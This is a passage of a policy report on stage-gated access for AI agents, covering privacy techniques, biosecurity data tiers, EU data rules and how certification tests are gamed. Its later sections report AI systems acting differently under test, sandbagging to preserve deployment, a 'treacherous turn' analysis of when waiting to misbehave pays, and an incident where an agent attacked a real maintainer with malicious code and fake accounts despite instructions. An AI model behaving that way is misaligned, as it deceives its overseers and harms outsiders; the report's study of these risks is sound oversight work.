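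Lermen and colleagues say that neither differential privacy nor an older method, *k*-anonymity, accounts for attacks by language models. *K*-anonymity makes each combination of certain details, such as age and postcode, apply to at least *k* people. The criticism is right about this method, because the publisher has to guess which details an attacker might know. Differential privacy doesn't depend on such a guess, but it is hard to apply to an interview because enough noise to hide the speaker would probably destroy the text.

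The main drawback is lost accuracy. Suppose the distributor caps each home's reading at 10 kilowatts and uses *ε* = 1. To hide any one home, the noise on a total must have a scale of 10 kilowatts, which gives a typical error of about 14 kilowatts. A district of 10,000 homes might use 20,000 kilowatts on a cold evening, so the error is less than 0.1%. For a street of 20 homes using 40 kilowatts, the error is 35%. The agent needs street totals to find the transformer that is about to fail, and an error that large makes them unreliable for this purpose.

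The loss also adds up across answers. If an agent asks the same question 100 times and averages the answers, most of the noise cancels out. The guarantee weakens too, since *k* answers at *ε* each have a total loss of up to *kε*. Half-hourly totals for one street over 30 days take 1,440 answers. Keeping the total loss at 1 would limit each answer to a loss of 1/1,440, and the noise would have a scale of 14,400 kilowatts on a street drawing 40 kilowatts. With more refined accounting, the loss grows roughly with the square root of the number of answers, if a small chance of a larger loss is acceptable, but the street totals would still be useless.

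A distributor using this method would need to keep one privacy budget for the whole dataset. If each certified agent had its own budget, two agents could exceed the limit by pooling their answers. Once the shared budget ran out, every agent would have to stop querying the dataset, however good its record.

### When open data is dangerous

Some data about viruses contains no names to remove but could still help a capable system do serious harm. *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues, 2026) proposes five Biosecurity Data Levels (BDLs), defined by what an AI model could learn from the data.

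| Level | What a model could learn | Proposed access |
|---|---|---|
| BDL-0 | Nothing on the list below; this covers the vast majority of biological data | Open |
| BDL-1 | General patterns in the genes and proteins of viruses that infect animals, plants and other complex organisms | Managed access, with logs and download limits |
| BDL-2 | How viruses that could cause pandemics in animals cross between species, survive outside a host or escape detection | Verified identity and a hardware key |
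| BDL-3 | What makes human viruses spread, cause severe disease or resist immunity and treatment | Approval of each use, in a secure research environment |
| BDL-4 | How variants of potential pandemic viruses become more dangerous than natural strains | Pre-screening, in a secure research environment |

Leaving data out of training can limit what a model can do. The developers of ESM3, a model of proteins, left out viral proteins, and it did noticeably worse on tasks involving viruses. Evo 2, a model of genomes, showed a similar gap. Some of the researchers behind the BDL proposal then trained Evo 2 further on viruses that infect humans, and it got better at predicting which variants of the COVID-19 virus could evade immunity. Leaving data out of an open model therefore gives little protection if anyone can download the same data and train the model on it.

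The proposal covers only newly created data. As Axios' *AI's big biosecurity blind spot* (2026) points out, nobody can recall high-risk data once it is on the open web. The Cognitive Revolution's *Bioinfohazards*, which accompanies an interview with Jassi Pannu, one of the researchers, says the proposal would restrict about 1% of biological data.

Open sharing speeds up research and lets scientists check one another's results, so even a narrow restriction reduces those benefits. A post from the University of Virginia, *Would data access controls have slowed the COVID-19 response?* (2026), calls the case for data levels compelling but asks how they would have worked early in that outbreak. Bloomfield and colleagues would lift the restrictions for any pathogen that is causing a significant, ongoing outbreak. But somebody has to declare that exception, and officials knew of only a few dozen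 cases when scientists first shared the virus's genome in early January 2020. The genome alone would have been BDL-1, which requires only managed access, but experiments on how the virus spreads would have faced the much slower BDL-3 process.

Access controls may also delay research. Bloomfield and colleagues report that committees at the US National Institutes of Health can take months over requests for human genetic data, and that applicants find it difficult or impossible to appeal. They want guaranteed deadlines, independent appeals and public money for a secure platform that small laboratories could use. They have greater doubts about the levels' assumption that a model needs experimental results to learn what makes a virus dangerous, because several models already predict viral fitness from sequences alone. If that ability improves, the higher levels will offer less protection, and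 regulators would have to restrict ordinary sequences, which far more scientists use.

These controls screen people and projects, so an AI agent would presumably share the access of the scientist it works for. A stage-gated scheme could still adopt the method of classifying data by what a capable system could do with it. The lowest tier would then hold data that has passed that test, rather than all public data. For an electricity grid, the same test would cover the aggregation risk that worries Ofgem.

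### Two European rules on supervised access

The EU has written two laws that let developers use sensitive data under supervision. One of them, the European Health Data Space (text on EUR-Lex), covers the reuse of health records for purposes such as research, including training and testing AI systems. Most of its rules on reuse apply from 26 March 2029, and those for genetic data apply from 2031.

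A company that wants the records must apply for a permit from a national health data access body, which normally decides within three months. The data is anonymised by default. If the company shows that anonymised data won't serve its purpose, it may use pseudonymised records, in which codes replace names and the access body or a trusted third party keeps the key. The company works on the records in a secure processing environment that logs all activity. It never receives a copy of them and may take out only non-personal data, after a review.

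A company that tries to identify anyone can be fined €20 million or 4% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The access body can also revoke the company's permit and exclude it for up to five years. Anonymous data can become identifiable over time, so for transfers outside the EU, the law classes some non-personal health data as highly sensitive if technology expected in the near future could be used to identify people.

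The permit names the people who may enter the environment and depends on the applicant's purpose, qualifications and safeguards, but not on how capable their AI system is. A hospital researcher with a weak model and one with the strongest model available would face the same criteria, although the second could probably identify far more patients. The European Commission could narrow this gap in the technical rules for these environments, due by March 2027, for example by requiring that models inside them have no web access.

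Article 59 of the EU's AI Act lets developers reuse personal data in regulatory sandboxes, where they build and test AI systems under an authority's supervision. The data must have been lawfully collected for another purpose, and the system must serve a substantial public interest in a listed area, according to the European Commission's *Article 59*. One such area is the safety and resilience of critical infrastructure, so a grid agent might qualify. Developers may use the data only if anonymised or synthetic data would not let them meet the Act's requirements for high-risk systems. They must keep it in an isolated environment, ensure its use does not lead to decisions about the people concerned, and delete it at the end. Other data-protection duties still apply, according to the European Commission's *Recital 140*. Countries have until 2 August 2027 to set up at least one sandbox, according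 to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026).

Under a stage-gated scheme, a system must prove reliable on less sensitive data before it can read real personal data. Article 59 reverses this order by letting an unfinished system read real personal data so that its developer can find out how it behaves. This is acceptable because the sandbox limits what can leave. An agent that identifies a household inside an isolated environment does much less harm than one that does so with an open connection to the web.

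### Data that a model has already learned

Stage-gated access relies on being able to demote an agent. This works for a live connection. If the distributor cancels the agent's credentials on Monday, the agent can't read Tuesday's meter readings. Copies and notes from before Monday remain, but the owner can at least search for and delete them.

Training is different because it spreads the effect of each record across millions or billions of the model's weights. Deleting the original file does not change the weights, and no index shows which of them hold information about the Smiths' holidays. A model can also name people without looking them up. With no web search, three of the models that Wen and Li tested identified the person interviewed in 15% to 28% of the interviews, using what they had learned in training. Those people had public pages, which the models may have seen many times, so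 a private meter record that appears once is probably much harder to recover.

The surest remedy is to retrain the model without the data, which can be very expensive. Researchers are working on ways to remove particular information from a trained model, but the data's owner has no easy way to check that it is gone. A developer can limit the problem by adding noise during training so that no single record changes the weights much. This is a form of differential privacy, and it reduces the model's accuracy somewhat.

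European rules only partly address what a model retains from its training data. A patient who opts out of the Health Data Space stops future permits from covering their records, but permits already granted continue. Article 59 of the AI Act requires developers to delete the personal data but doesn't mention the weights of a model trained on it. The Health Data Space's limit on downloads is more useful, because the access body would have to decide whether a trained model counts as non-personal data before allowing its download. For the most hazardous biological data, Bloomfield and colleagues would bar developers from exporting the weights at all.

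A stage-gated scheme should therefore treat permission to train on data as a higher tier than permission to query it. The distributor could let its agent look up household records under a certificate it can revoke, while the contract forbids the vendor to train on them. If the vendor trains on them anyway, demoting the agent achieves little, and the distributor would have to insist that the vendor withdraw the model.

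### What would show that a tier holds

A certifier could test the anonymised tier by attacking it, following the method in *LLM Anonymization Against Agentic Re-Identification* (2026). The paper takes 53 of Anthropic's interviews that an earlier attack had linked to a person or small group, rewrites them with an anonymising method, and gives each new version to three models with web search. It also counts how many useful facts survive the rewriting, because removing all the information would protect everyone but leave the data useless.

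For meter data, the distributor could recruit 300 volunteers, mix their records into the anonymised set and ask an AI system to identify them using facts that a neighbour or a social media page might reveal. The test should use the strongest system available, with web access, even if the agent seeking a certificate is much weaker, because records can leak and later models will read them. The certifier should inspect what the system finds as well as what it reports, and repeat the test when a much better model appears.

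Even if none of 300 volunteers were correctly matched, the distributor could conclude only that the match rate is below about 1%, with 95% confidence by the rule of three. In a dataset of a million homes, 10,000 families could still be identifiable. To show that fewer than ten were at risk, the distributor would need about 300,000 volunteers. For a large dataset, a differential privacy guarantee is stronger evidence, provided that someone checks the software that adds the noise and the record of how much of the privacy budget is left.

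To test the open tier, researchers can measure what a dataset adds to a system's abilities. They can train two copies of a model, one with the dataset and one without, and compare them on dangerous tasks, as the work on Evo 2 began to do. They would have to do this before the dataset is published, while it can still be withheld.

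## How developers game the tests that open the gate

A certificate that lets an AI agent operate a power grid is worth money to the agent's developer. The developer therefore has a reason to make the agent safer, but also to prepare it for the test in ways that don't. The economist Charles Goodhart noticed a similar problem in the 1970s, when statistics became unreliable once central bankers used them to steer the economy. People usually state Goodhart's law as "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

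The number of books in a child's home predicts success at school quite well. If a school admitted children on that basis, parents could buy books that nobody reads. *Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) uses this example to explain gaming, which need not be dishonest or against the rules. The paper models gaming as a contest in which one player publishes a rule and the other decides whether to change in response. The second player changes whenever doing so takes less money or effort than acceptance is worth, so a good rule relies on things that are hard to fake. A developer can easily produce a written safety policy, but would find it much harder to fake a winter of sound recommendations to the engineers of a real grid.

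*Strategic Classification is Causal Modeling in Disguise* (2019) distinguishes gaming from improvement. Gaming changes the test result but not the quality the test is meant to measure, while improvement changes both.

### A developer's choice

Suppose that top-tier access is worth 100 to a developer, who can either do real safety work or prepare only for the test.

| | Cost | Chance of passing | Expected gain |
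|---|---|---|---|
| Real safety work | 40 | 90% | 0.9 × 100 − 40 = 50 |
| Test preparation only | 5 | 80% | 0.8 × 100 − 5 = 75 |

Gaming is better by 25. If *q* is the chance that the certifier catches a developer who games the test, and *F* is the penalty, honest work pays only if

*q* × *F* > 25

With a 10% chance of detection, the penalty has to exceed 250, or two and a half times what the access is worth. If the only penalty is losing access, the developer loses at most 100, so the chance of detection has to exceed 25%.

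Gaming also makes a pass weaker evidence of safety. If 100 developers apply and all do real safety work, about 90 agents pass. If half of them only prepare for the test, 45 agents with real safety work and 40 without it pass, so 47% of the certificates go to agents that nobody has made safer. The pass rate falls only from 90% to 85%, which the certifier might not notice.

More valuable access can reduce the advantage of gaming. If access were worth 200, gaming would be better by only 15, because safe agents pass slightly more often and each pass is worth more. But if gamed agents passed as often as safe ones, no increase in the value of access would make the safety work worthwhile. *On classification of strategic agents who can both game and improve* (2022) shows that if real improvement is the cheapest way to pass, an examiner can simply test for the quality that matters. The difficult case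 is when gaming is cheaper, as in the table.

The model leaves out developers who would do the safety work anyway because they care about the result or fear losing customers. For these developers, the gap is smaller than 25 and may not exist.

### Volkswagen's emissions tests

From 2009, Volkswagen sold diesel cars in the United States with software that detected official emissions tests. According to a violation notice quoted in Scientific American's *Volkswagen Uses Software to Fool EPA Pollution Tests*, the software used the steering wheel's position, the car's speed, how long the engine had been running and the air pressure, all of which closely followed the fixed federal test procedure. EPA's *Learn About Volkswagen Violations* explains that the cars turned their emissions controls fully on only during the test. In normal driving they emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen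 oxides.

The deception came to light because researchers at West Virginia University measured the exhaust of diesel cars on the road in 2013 and reported the results in May 2014. California's air regulator and the Environmental Protection Agency followed up, and Volkswagen admitted to the software in September 2015. The company later pleaded guilty to three felonies and agreed to pay a $2.8 billion criminal penalty and $1.5 billion in civil claims. That is about $7,300 for each of the roughly 590,000 cars, on top of a multibillion-dollar settlement in 2016. The risk of such a penalty didn't deter the company for six years, presumably because the people responsible thought they were unlikely to be caught or didn't expect to pay so much.

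A developer could do the same with the software around an AI model. The software might recognise the certifier's account, or the simulated grid that every applicant has to operate, and switch the agent to a slower and more cautious setting. Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues (2026), in *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers*, note that regulators usually announce their audits or make them easy to detect. (A model may also learn to recognise tests without its developer intending it.)

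### Cruise's account of a crash

Cruise had passed its tests and held permits under California's staged scheme for driverless cars. On 2 October 2023, a human-driven car in San Francisco struck a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car, which ran over her and stopped. The Cruise car did not detect that she was underneath. It then tried to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet.

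Cruise staff met the state's Department of Motor Vehicles the next day. According to the suspension order from the California DMV (2023), the video they showed ended at the first stop, and they did not mention the second movement. The department learned about it from another government agency and received the full video ten days after the meeting. On 24 October it suspended Cruise's permits for deployment and driverless testing.

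Cruise then hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel to investigate. The firm found that Cruise had meant to play the full video in meetings with regulators, but that connection problems sometimes prevented this (Fortune, 2024). Staff never described the dragging aloud because they preferred to let the "video speak for itself". The firm did not conclude that Cruise had intentionally misled regulators (Michigan Public, 2024). But Cruise later admitted to a criminal charge of giving the federal road safety agency a false record with intent to influence its investigation. The Justice Department's *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation* says that Cruise's written report left out the dragging, even though it had to describe what happened after the crash.

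Losing access hurt Cruise far more than the $500,000 criminal fine. It paused its driverless taxis in every city where they ran, and the chief executive and other senior executives resigned. Detection also depended partly on luck, since the DMV might have taken much longer to find out if the two agencies had not shared information.

Cruise did not game a test, but a scheme that promotes AI agents on clean records would depend on the same kind of report.

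### Private tests on a public leaderboard

Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, ranks AI models by asking visitors to compare two anonymous answers and vote for the better one. A developer could test several variants privately, look at all the scores and publish only the best. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found that Meta tested 27 private variants in the month before it released Llama 4, and that Google tested 10 between January and March 2025. A high rank brings publicity but no access to data or infrastructure, so the incentive to game the ranking is probably weaker than for a grid certificate.

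Publishing only the best score from several variants of a model raises the published score even if the variants are identical, because each score depends partly on luck. If each score has a 95% margin of error of 21 points either way, the best of 27 identical models will score about 20 points too high on average. Singh and colleagues tested this on a small scale with two copies of a model from Cohere. The copies scored 1069 and 1052, and four other models ranked between them. Two slightly different versions of a larger model scored 1097 and 1059, with nine models in between. Several of the researchers work for Cohere, which competes with Meta and Google.

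Arena replied that the scores of the identical copies were within each other's margins of error. That is correct, but a developer who picks the luckier copy still gets the higher rank for a while. Arena calculated that this advantage is about 11 points after 50 private tests and 3,000 votes, and that it disappears as new votes arrive. It also argued that private testing helps developers find their best model. This is a fair defence of a ranking based on what people like, but a weaker defence of a safety test, because a variant that scored well by luck could do a lot of damage before enough new evidence arrives.

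Almost as soon as Meta released Llama 4, it emerged that the version Meta had entered in the ranking was customised to please voters and was not the one the public could download. In a statement quoted by Willison (2025), Arena said that Meta should have made this clearer. Arena published more than 2,000 of the comparisons and added the public version, which ranked far lower. Yann LeCun, Meta's departing chief AI scientist, later told the Financial Times that the Llama 4 results "were fudged a little bit" and that the team had used different models for different benchmarks.

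Arena has since tightened its rules. Its *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation* requires a developer who wants a score before release to confirm in writing that the tested model is identical to the one it will release, and Arena removes the model if they differ. Arena also marks the score of any privately tested model as preliminary until enough people have voted on the released version, though in its 2025 reply it had planned to do this only for developers who tested more than ten models in parallel. But developers may still test several variants in private and withdraw them without publishing a score. Singh and colleagues wanted Arena to publish every score permanently and to limit each developer to, for example, three private variants at a time.

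Other rankings have similar problems. OpenAI retired SWE-bench Verified, a widely used coding test, in February 2026, 18 months after releasing it. Ganhotra (2026), in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, blames faults including wrong answer keys and test material that had ended up in models' training data, and wants every leaderboard to publish an audit trail. Marie (2026), in *The Era of Agentic Benchmaxxing*, complains that developers still publish scores with very little information about the prompts, tools and methods behind them.

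### When selection looks like honest work

Selecting among many versions of an agent would also fool a certifier. Suppose an unsafe agent has a 5% chance of passing a test by luck. A developer who trains 50 unsafe versions and tries each on a copy of the test has a 92% chance of finding at least one that passes. The developer can then submit that version with accurate documents and real code.

In *Adversarial Multiplicity*, Chou, Huynh and colleagues (2026) compare this with directly editing a finished model. They worked with models that predict individual outcomes, such as whether a loan applicant will repay. By editing the model, they could reverse the decision for any person they tested in four datasets, with one exception, while keeping its overall accuracy within 1% of the original. The table shows which method an auditor could detect.

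| What the auditor receives | Edited model | Model selected from many |
|---|---|---|
| Documents and outputs | Passes | Passes |
| Also the ability to query the model | Passes | Passes |
| Also the training data and code | Caught | Passes |
| Also a search plan that the developer fixed in advance | Caught | Caught |

An auditor with full access to the code can retrain the selected model and get the same result, because the developer has hidden only the versions it rejected. Chou and colleagues therefore recommend pre-registration, in which developers commit to a plan for choosing a model before they start. Their results come from prediction models, not agents, but the argument about selection doesn't depend on the type of model. A developer could still search in secret before registering its plan, so the certifier would also need a way to check how much training the developer had done.

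### Assessors who need the work

Developers can also shop around for a certifier. If each of three assessors has a 30% chance of passing an unsafe agent, and they judge independently, a developer who can try all three has a 66% chance of getting at least one certificate. Brundage and colleagues want standard terms of engagement that prevent this.

When a developer pays its assessor, the assessor has a reason to be lenient even if the developer never asks for it. Brundage and colleagues warn of "rubber stamping", which they say occurred in financial auditing before the 2008 crisis. AI assessors also depend on developers for access to future models, so a harsh report could end their work.

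The best evidence on this problem comes from factories in the Indian state of Gujarat, which chose and paid the auditors who measured their pollution. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, found that these auditors systematically reported emissions just below the legal limit, although true emissions were typically higher. The researchers ran a two-year trial with 473 plants. For 233 of them, the researchers chose the auditors at random and paid them a fixed fee from a central pool, according to 3ie, which funds such evaluations. Independent agencies checked a random sample of the reports, and in the second year auditors also earned a bonus for accuracy. Auditors in the new system reported more truthfully, and the plants they audited polluted less.

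The last result matters most for stage-gated access because it shows that more honest testing can lead companies to improve what is measured. But the trial tested a package of reforms, so it can't separate the effect of the central pool from the effects of the checks and the bonus. Pollution is also easier to remeasure than the safety of an AI agent. An inspector can return to the same chimney with another instrument, while two competent assessors may disagree about whether an agent's recommendation was dangerous.

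### Hidden incidents and divided systems

A rule that promotes agents only if they have had no critical incident gives developers a strong reason to hide one. Suppose a developer would lose a promotion worth 100 if an incident came to light, and the chance of discovery is 10%. The developer is better off reporting the incident only if the penalty for hiding it is more than 1,000, four times the penalty needed to deter gaming in the earlier example. If an honest report led only to a delay, with a loss of 10, a penalty above 100 would be enough. The Agentic Trust Framework demotes its most trusted agents after any significant incident, so it would need a very good way to discover unreported incidents. Brundage and colleagues add that public reports can bring hostile press coverage, which may discourage both developers and assessors from being frank.

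Developers can also avoid a gate by splitting a system into smaller ones. If every agent that can cut off more than 200 homes needs the top certificate, a developer might supply ten agents that can each cut off 150, or 1,500 in total. *From Linear Risk to Emergent Harm* (2025) treats this sort of response as ordinary business behaviour. As obligations grow with assessed risk, firms try to reduce their formal exposure or move functions to other organisations. To prevent this, a certifier would need to add up what all of a developer's agents can do on the same network.

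A system can also stay under a threshold without its developer trying to evade it. Some rules for advanced AI apply only to models whose initial training used more than a certain amount of computing power. Brundage and colleagues point out that later training and the computing power used to run a model now matter more, so a model can gain dangerous abilities while its initial training figure stays the same.

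### How remedies change the calculation

The next table applies several remedies to the developer's choice between real safety work and test preparation. Retakes are free, and each test in the set of three costs a developer who games it 5.

| Change to the scheme | Gain from safety work | Gain from gaming |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50 | 75 |
| Secret test that 55% of gamed agents pass | 50 | 50 |
| The same secret test with one retake | 59 | 75 |
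| Three independent tests, all of which the agent must pass | 33 | 36 |
| A 10% chance of detection each year for three years, with a penalty of 100 | 50 | 48 |
| A 10% chance of detection overall, with a penalty of 250 | 50 | 50 |

Secret tests make preparation less useful. Volkswagen's software relied on a test procedure that was fixed and public. But Hardt and colleagues warn that information about a secret rule may leak, and that outsiders can often work out the rule from the results. Retakes make this easier, and in the table a single retake can undo the benefit of secrecy even if the developer learns nothing from the first attempt. Certifiers should therefore limit retakes and change the questions each time.

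Godinot and colleagues propose having the developer's model answer a large set of questions and hiding only which answers the auditor will use. To conceal a fault, the developer would have to falsify many more answers, which makes detection more likely. Their experiments concern unfair decisions, so a certifier would have to adapt the method to an agent that carries out long tasks.

*AI Deployment Authorisation* would set a separate minimum for each quality, so high accuracy could not make up for poor human control. In the table, three independent tests nearly remove the advantage of gaming but also reduce an honest developer's gain from 50 to 33, because a safe agent sometimes fails by chance. *Incentive Aware AI Regulations* (2026) warns that shifting the burden of proof to developers may also favour large firms.

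Random checks after certification raise the chance of catching a developer who gamed the test, and the Volkswagen and Gujarat cases both support using them. The checks have to differ from the original test, because Volkswagen's cars would have passed again if the EPA had only repeated its laboratory procedure. For a grid agent, an inspector could compare a random sample of its real recommendations with what the certified version recommends for the same readings.

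This comparison would also help catch a developer who submits one version and deploys another. *Leveraging Imperfect Sources to Detect Fairwashing in Black-Box Auditing* (2023) explains that an auditor must determine whether the model it queries is the one in use or a compliant substitute. If the auditor can inspect the files, a version fingerprint is enough to tell. Otherwise the auditor has to look for changes in how the model answers, as the tool stampr-AI does. Fingerprints would have exposed the difference between Meta's two versions of Llama 4, but not Volkswagen's cheating, because the cars it sold ran the same software as the cars it tested.

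Protected reporting makes it less risky to admit a mistake. In American aviation, NASA has collected confidential reports from pilots and others since 1976, and the regulator generally waives penalties for unintentional violations that they report promptly. The reports have revealed many hazards, but because they are voluntary, they can't show how often incidents happen. A certifier of AI agents would also need sources such as the distributor's outage records and staff who can report a concern without losing their jobs. Brundage and colleagues also suggest bounties for whistleblowers.

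Liability raises the penalty, but only up to what the developer can pay. If a small company has assets of 50, the chance of detection must exceed 50% before honest work is more profitable than cheating, however large the nominal fine. Compulsory insurance would help, because the insurer could afford the damages and would have a reason to inspect the agent before setting a premium. Volkswagen's history suggests that a large penalty does little to deter cheating if managers expect to escape it.

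Random assignment of assessors, payment from a pool and independent rechecks have the strongest support, since a randomised trial tested them together. On-road measurement is also well supported as a way to detect cheating, although one scandal isn't enough to tell how many companies such measurement deters. Theory and laboratory experiments support pre-registration and hidden questions, but there is little evidence for them from actual certification.

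### Measuring whether gates increase gaming

Nobody has measured how much gaming an access gate causes, because no complete scheme is running. The auditors' figures in Gujarat suggest checking the scores near the pass mark. Suppose an agent needs 95% accuracy, and the certifier's records show 60 agents scoring between 95% and 96% but only five between 94% and 95%. Gaming could explain the difference, or some developers may have honestly improved their agents until they just passed. To find out, the certifier could give agents on both sides of the line a new test. If those that passed do no better than those that failed, their original scores were probably inflated.

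Researchers could run a stronger study by introducing the gate for some types of infrastructure before others. Every agent would take the usual test and then a hidden one. Suppose agents score an average of three points lower on the hidden test before the gate exists and ten points lower afterwards, while the gap stays at three points for agents that face no gate. The gate would then have inflated scores on the usual test by about seven points. Researchers should also compare minor incidents in use, since real improvement ought to reduce them and gaming would not. The certifier would have to record failed and withdrawn attempts from the start, because researchers can't tell from the passing agents' scores how many versions each developer tried.

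## When the AI system itself behaves differently under test

A developer who games a test leaves evidence, such as rejected versions, emails and colleagues who know about it. An AI system that behaves well only under test could mislead both the certifier and its own developer without leaving such evidence. Writers on AI risk described this possibility years ago. Today's leading models often recognise when they are being tested, although that alone doesn't show that they behave worse when they aren't.

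### The treacherous turn and the King Lear problem

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom imagined an AI system whose aims conflict with those of its makers. While the system is weak, open misbehaviour would lead people to correct it or switch it off, so cooperating serves its aims better. Once nobody can stop it, it no longer has a reason to cooperate, and its behaviour changes without warning. Bostrom called this the treacherous turn. Good behaviour while a system is weak is poor evidence of safety, because a safe system and a dangerous one biding its time would both behave well.

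In *AI Safety Seems Hard to Measure* (Cold Takes), Holden Karnofsky argues that people can observe how an AI system behaves while they control it, but can't safely test how it would behave if they didn't. He compares this to King Lear, who gives his kingdom to the two daughters who flatter him and learns of their contempt once he has no power over them. Karnofsky also describes a "Lance Armstrong problem", after the cyclist who hid his doping for years. If new training reduces the deception that researchers see, the system may have become more honest or better at hiding its deception. It may also have become better at judging when it would get caught, which Karnofsky thinks could be useful if audits in real use were frequent enough.

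Both writers had in mind systems that might take control of the world, but stage-gated access could fail with a far less powerful one. The system would only need to have a goal it could achieve with switching commands, and to recognise that good behaviour now leads to access to those commands later. A public list of stages makes this link easier to recognise, since the list may be in a model's training data.

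### When waiting pays

Suppose a system gains *s* by misbehaving now and would gain *S* by misbehaving after promotion. Let *q* be the chance of promotion if it behaves well, and *d* a discount for delay, which includes the chance that somebody retrains or replaces the system first. Waiting pays when

*d* × *q* × *S* > *s*

If *dq* is 0.5, waiting is worth more to the system than acting at once whenever promotion would more than double its gains. In the earlier expected-harm example, a dangerous system did harm of 1 in the low tier and 100 in the top tier. If the system's gains are in the same proportion, waiting is worth 50 to it and acting at once is worth 1.

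A certifier can't easily lower *q* for dangerous systems alone, because it can't distinguish a dangerous system that behaves perfectly from a safe one. Frequent replacement may lower *d*, since an agent whose developer releases a new version every two months might be replaced before a six-month trial ends. But if the next version has the same hidden aims, the agent loses little by leaving the opportunity to its successor.

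Dividing one promotion into seven makes the final prize less tempting only if the whole climb becomes slower or less certain. With *dq* at 0.5 for each step, seven steps that each multiply the prize by 1.93 lead from 1 to 100, and waiting is never worthwhile. But a patient system then has less than a 1% chance of reaching the top (0.5<sup>7</sup> = 1/128). If that is mostly because *q* is low, nearly all the safe systems fail as well.

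The economist Joel Watson studied a similar problem between people in *Starting Small and Renegotiation* (1999) and *Starting Small and Commitment* (2002). Neither partner knows whether the other would profit from betrayal, so they begin with low stakes and raise them over time. Watson found that trustworthy partners can build cooperation this way even if they begin with little trust. The result depends on untrustworthy partners being impatient enough that some betray early instead of waiting for the largest stakes. Business partners usually prefer money now to money later, but nobody knows whether an AI system with hidden aims would be similarly impatient.

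In the expected-harm example, 10% of systems were dangerous, and the low stage exposed 80% of those. If a share *w* of the dangerous systems instead behaves safely at the low stage and causes harm only after advancing, and the rest behave as before, the expected harm per system is 2.1 + 7.9*w*.

| Share of dangerous systems that wait | Expected harm per system | Chance that a promoted system is dangerous | Largest delay cost worth bearing, per harmless system |
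|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.1 | 2.2% | 8.8 |
| A quarter | 4.1 | 4.3% | 6.6 |
| Half | 6.1 | 6.3% | 4.4 |
| All | 10 | 10% | 0 |

If they all wait, the loss returns to 10, the same as with open access, and the delay to harmless systems brings no benefit. A longer trial doesn't help either, because a system that has decided to wait is as certain to stay clean for eight years as for eight weeks. Limits on each action help because they reduce *S*. If the grid controller prevents any agent from cutting off more than 200 homes in total, the system has less to gain by waiting.

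### Recognising a test and acting on it

A model that recognises a test may behave exactly as it would have anyway, or it may become more careful, perhaps because its training rewarded caution in situations that look like tests. Neither response requires a hidden aim, meaning a goal that the model conceals and pursues against its instructions. But if a model is more careful under test, whatever the reason, its certificate overstates how safe it is.

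Anthropic measures whether a model recognizes a test partly by examining the model's internal activity. Investigators use interpretability tools to translate some of this activity into readable form, and a judge scores each test transcript from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means the model internally treated the situation as a test and this shaped a concrete choice. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 scored 6 or more in 43% of transcripts, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5.

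These scores combine recognising a test with acting on that recognition, but they don't show whether the model behaved better or worse as a result. Cheema complains that Anthropic's system card for Mythos 5.2 gives little or no estimate of the effect's direction or size, both of which a certifier would need to correct a test score. The 43% also comes from artificial audits, so it doesn't mean that the model suspects a test in 43% of its ordinary work.

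Earlier system cards give some idea of the effect. Upstox reports that Claude Opus 4.6 reasoned about whether it was being tested, and that Anthropic found this had a "moderate effect" on its behaviour, generally making it more compliant. Anthropic thought it could still find the important problems through better tests, interpretability tools and observation of real use. *Evaluation Awareness*, a summary of the system card for the later Mythos Preview, puts the rate of unspoken suspicion of a test at about 29%. Spoken comments about being tested rose by about 30% compared with Opus 4.6, but Anthropic attributed this more to additional refusals and their wording than to a large change in how the model reasoned.

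### Sandbagging

Whether sandbagging would help a system gain access depends on what the test measures. A system whose goal is access to meter records would gain by failing a test of whether it can identify families from those records, since a poor score makes it look safer, but it would gain nothing by failing an accuracy test.

Evidence of deliberate underperformance, or sandbagging, is mixed. According to its *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025), METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, used an AI system to review GPT-5's reasoning. METR concluded that strategic underperformance was unlikely, although the review found many cases of cheating. Anthropic's monitoring of Mythos Preview found no sandbagging, according to *Reckless Agentic Behavior*. But the evaluator Apollo Research found that Meta's Muse Spark underperformed to preserve its deployment. The model named Apollo and METR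 in its reasoning and described the test scenarios as traps.

Sandbagging is also hard to detect. In *Updates on AISI's work*, the AI Security Institute (AISI), a UK government body that tests leading models, describes its trial of ten detection methods. One team trained some models to underperform, and another team could not reliably identify them. Training a suspect model on one correct example recovered the hidden ability, but it also improved some models that had not been trained to underperform, causing false alarms.

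### An attack that the model called harmful

In late July 2026, the UK AISI was testing how well AI agents could attack simulated computer networks. It gave the agents internet access and turned off some of their safety filters. In 19 of 122 attempts, agents took unsanctioned action on the live internet, according to the incident report quoted by Willison. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5 did so in nine of its 43 runs. In the worst case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real open-source project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. The attempt failed, and UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) says it caused no real-world harm.

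Mythos 5 had described the maintainer as a simulated character. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) examined whether this was an honest mistake. The researchers replayed the situation offline, adding up to 16 pieces of information to the model's notes that suggested or stated that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the test. With about four additions, Mythos 5 usually said, when asked directly, that an attack would be harmful and out of scope. With all 16, it still continued the attack in all 25 runs. When the researchers also added an explicit instruction not to attack, it continued in three of 25 runs.

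Five other models, from Anthropic and OpenAI, also often continued in situations where they said an attack would harm real people. A certifier therefore learns little about an agent's conduct by asking what it would do. An agent could correctly explain why nobody should energise a power line during repairs, then do so midway through a long task.

Järviniemi and colleagues tested eight models in 100 invented scenarios, in which each model had an assigned target but could choose to attack an outsider instead.

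| Model | Runs in which it tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider | Main reason given when it did not |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical barriers |
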